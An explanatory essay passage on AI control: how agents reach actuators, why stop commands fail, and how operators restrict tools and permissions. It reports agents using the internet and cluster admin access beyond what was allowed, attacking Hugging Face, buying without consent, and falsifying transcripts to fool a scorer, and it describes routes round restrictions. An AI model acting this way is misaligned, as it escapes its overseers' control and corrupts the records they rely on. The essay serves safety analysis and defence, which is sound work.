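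The dependence also deters only a system that plans for its own survival. Computer viruses have done billions of dollars of damage without any plan. Wijk and colleagues describe how, during the attack on Hugging Face, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. The prospect of a power cut in a month may not deter an agent that will give up its own run to learn about a scorer. The limit on how much harm a short-lived agent can do may matter more, but that limit depends on what the agent can reach, since an agent attacking a power grid would need to work for only a few hours.

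The third premise may not stay true for long either. In their 2025 essay on an "industrial explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that physical production could grow very fast once AI can do all mental work. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and output might rise tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers. Robot factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become more than 10 million in ten years.

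That estimate assumes that AI has already automated all mental work and that mines, permits and supply chains keep up. Factories are slow to build, and a single missing component can hold up a production line. Even so, the first stage needs no robots and would be highly profitable for the companies involved. People might therefore enthusiastically help an AI become self-sufficient, and be paid for removing whatever protection its dependence on them offers.

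### When a stop command fails

People who supervise an AI system need an actuator too. If a person decides to stop a training run, something still has to end the programs, close the network connection or cut the power. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a safety approach that looks for failures in this kind of control loop. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the model to a particular system.

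An analyst using STPA first draws the control loop. For an AI system, the controller is the staff and their monitoring software, the controlled process is the AI, and the actuator is whatever carries out the staff's commands. She then asks how each command could lead to harm. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or end it too soon. The actuator may also fail to carry out a command that was correct. A stop command can itself be dangerous, as with a flying drone. OpenAI's two incidents provide examples of the other failures:

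| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, but the warning led to no effective stop |
| The command comes too late | On 20 September, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |
| The stop ends too soon | OpenAI resumed its tests after repairs in early July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
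| The actuator doesn't carry it out | The September run should have stopped automatically but kept going |

The last example could also belong in the first row, depending on whether the monitoring software failed to send the command or sent it without effect. The repair depends on which happened, because better detection wouldn't fix a stop command that does nothing. The September failure also caused a second one, because staff had expected the run to stop by itself and, when it didn't, were unsure whether they should have stopped it.

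In May the problem was communication between people. The leaders who responded to a fault on 5 July didn't know how significant the earlier observations were, so they treated the fault as a security problem and let testing resume after repairs. By contrast, AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of its alert on 28 July, even though its monitoring wasn't designed for that test. The agents had started their unsanctioned actions three days earlier, so most of the delay came before the alert.

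A controller also depends on accurate feedback. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and made no apparent effort to hide this from people, but a supervisor relying on the transcripts would have seen the same false record. A system that can edit its own records has an actuator that lengthens the time t, even if it can't affect anything outside the company.

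OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limits how long staff can delay, but at their average rate in July, agents would have exchanged almost 300 messages in that time. The company says it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would be faster but would rely more heavily on the part of the process that failed in September.

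The most worrying failure is one in which the AI can reach the actuator its supervisors would use to stop it. By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to the OpenAI cluster that supported their virtual machines. Administrators can usually start, stop and change whatever runs on a cluster, so the agents might have been able to interfere with a stop command. OpenAI doesn't report that they tried to, and it managed to end the runs. To know whether it could rely on doing so again, it would have to check whether the agents could reach any of the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown.

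## Restricting actuators, and the pressure to add them

If operators can't be sure of stopping an AI system in time, they can limit its actions beforehand. They can remove an actuator, narrow what it can do, require permission for each use, or allow every actuator but forbid certain combinations, in order from strictest to mildest. Each of these limits makes the system less useful, so operators face pressure to relax it.

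### Four kinds of restriction

If a company's AI assistant can send email, the company can remove this actuator by deleting the email tool and the password it uses. Nobody then has to judge individual messages, but the assistant can't send useful ones either.

Narrowing an actuator blocks only some of its actions. An assistant might be able to email colleagues but not outsiders, or a purchasing agent might have a limit of $50 per order. Software can enforce such limits as fast as the agent acts, but whoever sets them has to predict which actions will be harmful. Permitted actions can also add up. An agent with a limit of $50 per order can spend $5,000 in 100 orders, so it also needs a limit on total daily spending.

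If a person must approve each use of an actuator, the agent can still take all the same actions, but it works more slowly. At 300 requests a day and 10 seconds per decision, approval takes someone 50 minutes a day. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator was told only to find the cheapest option but bought it without asking, even though OpenAI had trained it to get consent before any purchase. Training can make a model likely to ask, but reliably blocking the purchase when it doesn't ask requires separate software.

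The mildest restriction forbids only certain combinations of actuators. If an agent can read private documents, read messages from strangers and send messages, a stranger can easily steal the documents by sending it a message with instructions to forward them. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, and the user can still use all three by splitting them across separate sessions. But the operator has to know which combinations are dangerous, and ten actuators form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The sessions must also be isolated from each other, because otherwise an agent could save a private document in one session and send it in the next.

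### Least privilege and least functionality

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. A backup program, for instance, needs to read files but doesn't need to change the originals. The related principle of least functionality is that a system should have only the features its purpose requires, so a computer used only for backups shouldn't have an email program.

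Least privilege limits permissions, while least functionality limits which actuators exist. The difference matters when an agent or an attacker gains access that nobody granted. Anyone who obtains administrator rights on the backup computer can use an email program that was off limits, but if the computer has no email program, they first have to install one. Least functionality therefore reduces the number of actuators the operator grants and makes others harder to reach.

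Both principles depend on how narrowly someone defines the job. An agent fixing one bug may need access to only a single folder, but one told to "maintain our software" may need access to nearly everything. A general assistant has no fixed job, so its operator can't apply either principle until a user asks for something. One solution is to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards.

### A coding agent without internet access

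If an operator cuts off a coding agent's internet access but still lets it edit files and run code, the agent can't upload the company's source code, attack a website or rent more computers. It also can't come across malicious instructions on web pages, although it may still find some in the project's own files.

An agent that can edit files but has no network access can still delete every file it has permission to edit, or change the tests so that a faulty program passes. It can also write a program that sends data out once the user runs it on a connected computer, in which case the user acts as the agent's actuator. This is slower than a web request and gives the user a chance to notice the problem, but few people carefully read 2,000 lines of new code before running it.

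The user can no longer have the agent look up current documentation, install new software packages, or test the program against an outside service. The operator can restore some of this by storing copies of the documentation and packages, but must also secure any service that supplies them. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandboxes had an internal service for installing software, and agents in them still reached the internet.

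Milder restrictions cost the user less:

| Restriction on internet access | What the agent can still do online | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing directly | Live documentation, new packages and tests against outside services |
| Narrow it to approved sites | Read those sites and send them anything they accept | Everything on other sites |
| Require approval for each request | Anything a person approves | Time, and the option of leaving the agent to work overnight |
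| Forbid it in sessions with private code | Anything, as long as the private code is out of reach | Looking things up while working on private code |

These restrictions protect a well-meaning user from the agent's mistakes and from strangers who try to misuse it. But a malicious user who runs the agent on his own computer can reconnect the actuators. A company that runs the agent on its own servers can keep the restrictions in place whatever the user wants.

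### The Loss of Control Playbook

An operator would ideally know what a model can do before deciding which actuators are too dangerous to grant it. The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix and colleagues, November 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to avoid this question. It points out that researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how strong each would have to be. Capabilities that aren't dangerous on their own might also be dangerous in combination.

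They therefore recommend limiting three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context**, meaning the task together with the setting. An AI that transliterates old documents for an army is in the same setting as one that helps to select targets, but a malfunction would do much less harm.
- **Affordances**, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. These include actuators such as email, and also resources such as a cloud computing account.
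- **Permissions**, which determine how the system may use its affordances. For example, it might have permission to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any.

For each affordance, the operator first asks whether the task requires it. If it does, she lists every action the affordance would make possible and uses permissions to rule out as many of the harmful ones as she can. She should also allow for the possibility that an advanced system will manipulate people into giving it more affordances. Stix and colleagues regard critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as especially risky settings. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

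Officials can use the method before researchers agree on how to measure capabilities, but listing every action that an affordance makes possible still requires some idea of what the model could do with it. A weak model might use a cloud account only to store files, whereas a strong one might use it to give itself more privileges. An operator can be cautious and assume the model is very capable, but she will then refuse some affordances that would have been harmless.

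Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that the restrictions limit what a system is useful for, and that a sufficiently advanced system might get around them. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, warns that economic and strategic pressure may weaken the restrictions over time. It recommends using the restrictions to delay a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a severe loss of control. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can already get around some restrictions, though with far less serious consequences.

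### RAND's proposals for robots

Vermeer and colleagues apply least functionality to the design of robots. A manufacturer should have to justify each capability it adds. If a robot doesn't handle objects, it shouldn't have manipulators, and its designers should consider giving it fewer joints. Its motors should be no faster or stronger than the job requires, and its onboard computer should be no more powerful than the job requires. A robot that cares for elderly people might have a weak grip and a limited range of motion so that it can't pinch them while lifting.

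Speed limits are particularly effective because halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Limits built into the hardware are harder to get around than limits in software, because a hijacker may be able to delete a speed limit from a program but can't push a small motor past its maximum force.

Fewer joints don't always make a robot safer. A designer who includes only the six joints an arm needs to place an object will leave out a seventh that helps keep its elbow away from people. The principle of least functionality works better if the robot's task is defined to include doing the work safely.

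The same problem arises with radio receivers. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning wireless reception in mobile robots so that nobody can hijack them remotely, and allowing software updates only at authorised wired charging stations. But they also want a person to be able to steer a malfunctioning robot away from danger, so they make an exception for an encrypted channel to an authorised controller. That channel is an obvious target for a hijacker.

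Their strictest proposals forbid certain combinations of AI and actuators. They would ban the civilian sale of weaponised, generally capable robots that run AGI, and they suggest using only specialised AI in the controllers of mobile machines. Other restrictions would depend on where a machine is used. A robot vacuum cleaner would be acceptable in most homes and offices, but not in a military command centre or the Oval Office.

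Vermeer and colleagues expect such bans to be hard to enforce. A manufacturer might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, for instance by selling a robot without hands but with sockets that fit them. Inspectors would also struggle to check millions of machines. The greater difficulty is economic, because the mobility and dexterity that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions that would reduce the risk without a cost to the economy.

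### The case for banning fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) argues against building software agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set. The researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to finish. At these four levels, developers determine which functions exist, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, which in effect lets it add to its own actuators, and it may create security breaches that the developers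 didn't foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and judged how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, while greater autonomy has both benefits and risks for assistance and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm. They also considered the argument that fully autonomous AGI could help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and replied that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it.

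How much their proposal would ban depends on the phrase "beyond constraints". Their table of levels omits it, so every agent that writes and runs code falls in the top level, including most coding agents, even ones without internet access. Their written definition includes the phrase, so it would allow a coding agent whose sandbox contains it. A regulator using that definition would need a way to test sandboxes, and OpenAI believed in July 2026 that its agents had no internet access.

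### Laws that limit outputs

Some laws already limit what a machine can do, regardless of how it makes decisions. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop, whether a simple switch or a neural network controls the motors. EU rules for the lowest-risk class of drone flights set a maximum height of 120 metres and forbid dropping anything. EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to limit the value and volume of their orders, and to be able to cancel every unexecuted order at once.

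Such rules don't have to change when models improve, since a limit of 120 metres applies equally to next year's drone software. Rules about models need more frequent revision. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough for extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whether or not the model controls anything.

Restricting access to a model can also be much blunter than restricting its outputs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored full access in early July, after training a classifier to block the jailbreak that had worried the government.

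The AI Act also has a rule about outputs, which requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed this and its other requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart. He also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents,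 and mostly the legal authority in cases of informational, economic or social harm. The classifications were based only on the reports, which may not mention every attempt to stop a system, so the 80% is a rough estimate.

### Tools, agents and bounded services

Restrictions are unlikely to last if the people who keep them lose to competitors who don't. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build "tool AI" instead of agents. A tool would calculate which action best achieves a goal, as an agent does, but it would show the user the result and leave the decision to her instead of taking the action itself. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought tool AI would be much safer, and that most software already worked this way.

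The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools will tend to lose to agents, partly because people are slow. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the software needs 5 seconds for each. An agent finishes in just over four minutes. If a person spends another 55 seconds reading and carrying out each step, the job takes 50 minutes.

Branwen's other reason is that a system becomes more intelligent by acting. It can choose which data to look at, run an experiment, or decide how long to work on a problem. Good evidence now supports this. The best AI forecasters research a question on the web before answering it, and nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts at robot tasks included at least one failed action. A system that gave all its instructions in advance couldn't have responded to those failures.

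The pressure is stronger if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an agent saves a company $400 a day in staff time but has a 1% chance each day of doing $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 a day, so overall it would be better to restrict the agent. But if the company pays for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $100 a day, and it gains an average of $300 a day by lifting the restriction. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would give it a financial reason to keep the restriction, at least if it could afford to pay.

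Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a general agent, each doing a specified task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Together, these services could do whatever people wanted from a general agent, including developing new services. A service can take actions to complete its task, so it keeps much of the speed and feedback that Branwen considered decisive. On this view, a company with such services gains little by giving one system an open-ended goal and every available actuator.

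But someone has to coordinate the services. If a company uses a planning model to choose services, run them and respond to the results, the combined system is an agent with all the services' actuators. Drexler's limits then hold only if the planning model's task is also bounded.

### How quickly agents are gaining tools

Stein provides the best measure of what developers and users choose. He tracked tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools. Stein collected servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and used a language model to remove entries that weren't real servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. He then used the model to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act.

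| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share for registered companies' tools | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

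The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study gives 24% instead of 27% as the starting share for action tools, which makes little difference to the trend. The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold while the number of tools rose 36-fold, so payments don't seem to have grown unusually fast. The growth in payment servers is still notable. Early in 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because such an agent could empty a user's bank account.

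The figures give some support to both Drexler and Branwen. About 86% of the published tools work only in a narrow setting, such as a single company's service, as Drexler's bounded services would. But the general-purpose tools, which can do almost anything and make up 14% of the total, received 45% of the downloads over the whole period.

Download figures count installations, however, so a tool that someone installs once and uses every day counts less than one that a program reinstalls on each new virtual machine. Stein had these figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and they leave out tools that companies host themselves. They also treat one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, even if the user wanted only one. And 13 servers received 79% of the downloads from one of the two main sources, so the popularity of a few browser tools could account for much of the rise in action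 tools.

The model classifies tools fairly reliably by what they do, but less reliably by whether they are general-purpose. People who classified samples of 100 items agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 72% of the time on whether it is general-purpose.

The figures also provide little evidence about physical actuators. About 67% of the tools are for software development and other computing work. Stein counts robot arms, laboratory equipment and drones as action tools, but only 664 tools, or 0.4%, support industrial and agricultural work. Some of those may only read data. Robot manufacturers would normally connect motors through their own software, which wouldn't appear in a public list.

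Some operators may be adding actuators while still limiting how long an agent can use them unsupervised. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those who deploy agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### Why one general-purpose tool defeats a count

Limiting the number of tools does little to restrict an agent that has a web browser, because it can use the browser to log in to a bank, publish a post or order chemicals. Banning particular tools has a similar weakness. As Stein points out, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right access key. An operator who removes only the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open. These weaknesses matter more as general-purpose tools spread, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involve tools that act rather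 than only read.

Approval also works less well for general tools. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, so a reviewer knows what to look for, but a browser can download a necessary file or malware with the same click. The coding agent Claude Code lets users permit or block specific narrow tools, but asks them to review potentially risky uses of general ones, such as fetching data from a website. Stein expects these reviews to become arduous as agents use general tools more.

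Agents also increasingly help make their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. If an agent can write a tool for one task and delete it afterwards, the tool may never appear in an inventory. An operator can then learn little about what the agent can do from a list of approved tools, unless the operator also restricts the code the agent can run.

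Limits are more robust when they apply where the action takes effect. If a bank caps an agent's account at $100 a day, the cap applies whether the agent uses a payment tool, a browser or a program it wrote itself. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could similarly require a person to authenticate large transfers and legal registrations. For this to work, the bank or registry must either detect that an agent is acting or apply the same check to everyone. The operator of the receiving service must also be willing to refuse requests, and many websites accept whatever a visitor sends.
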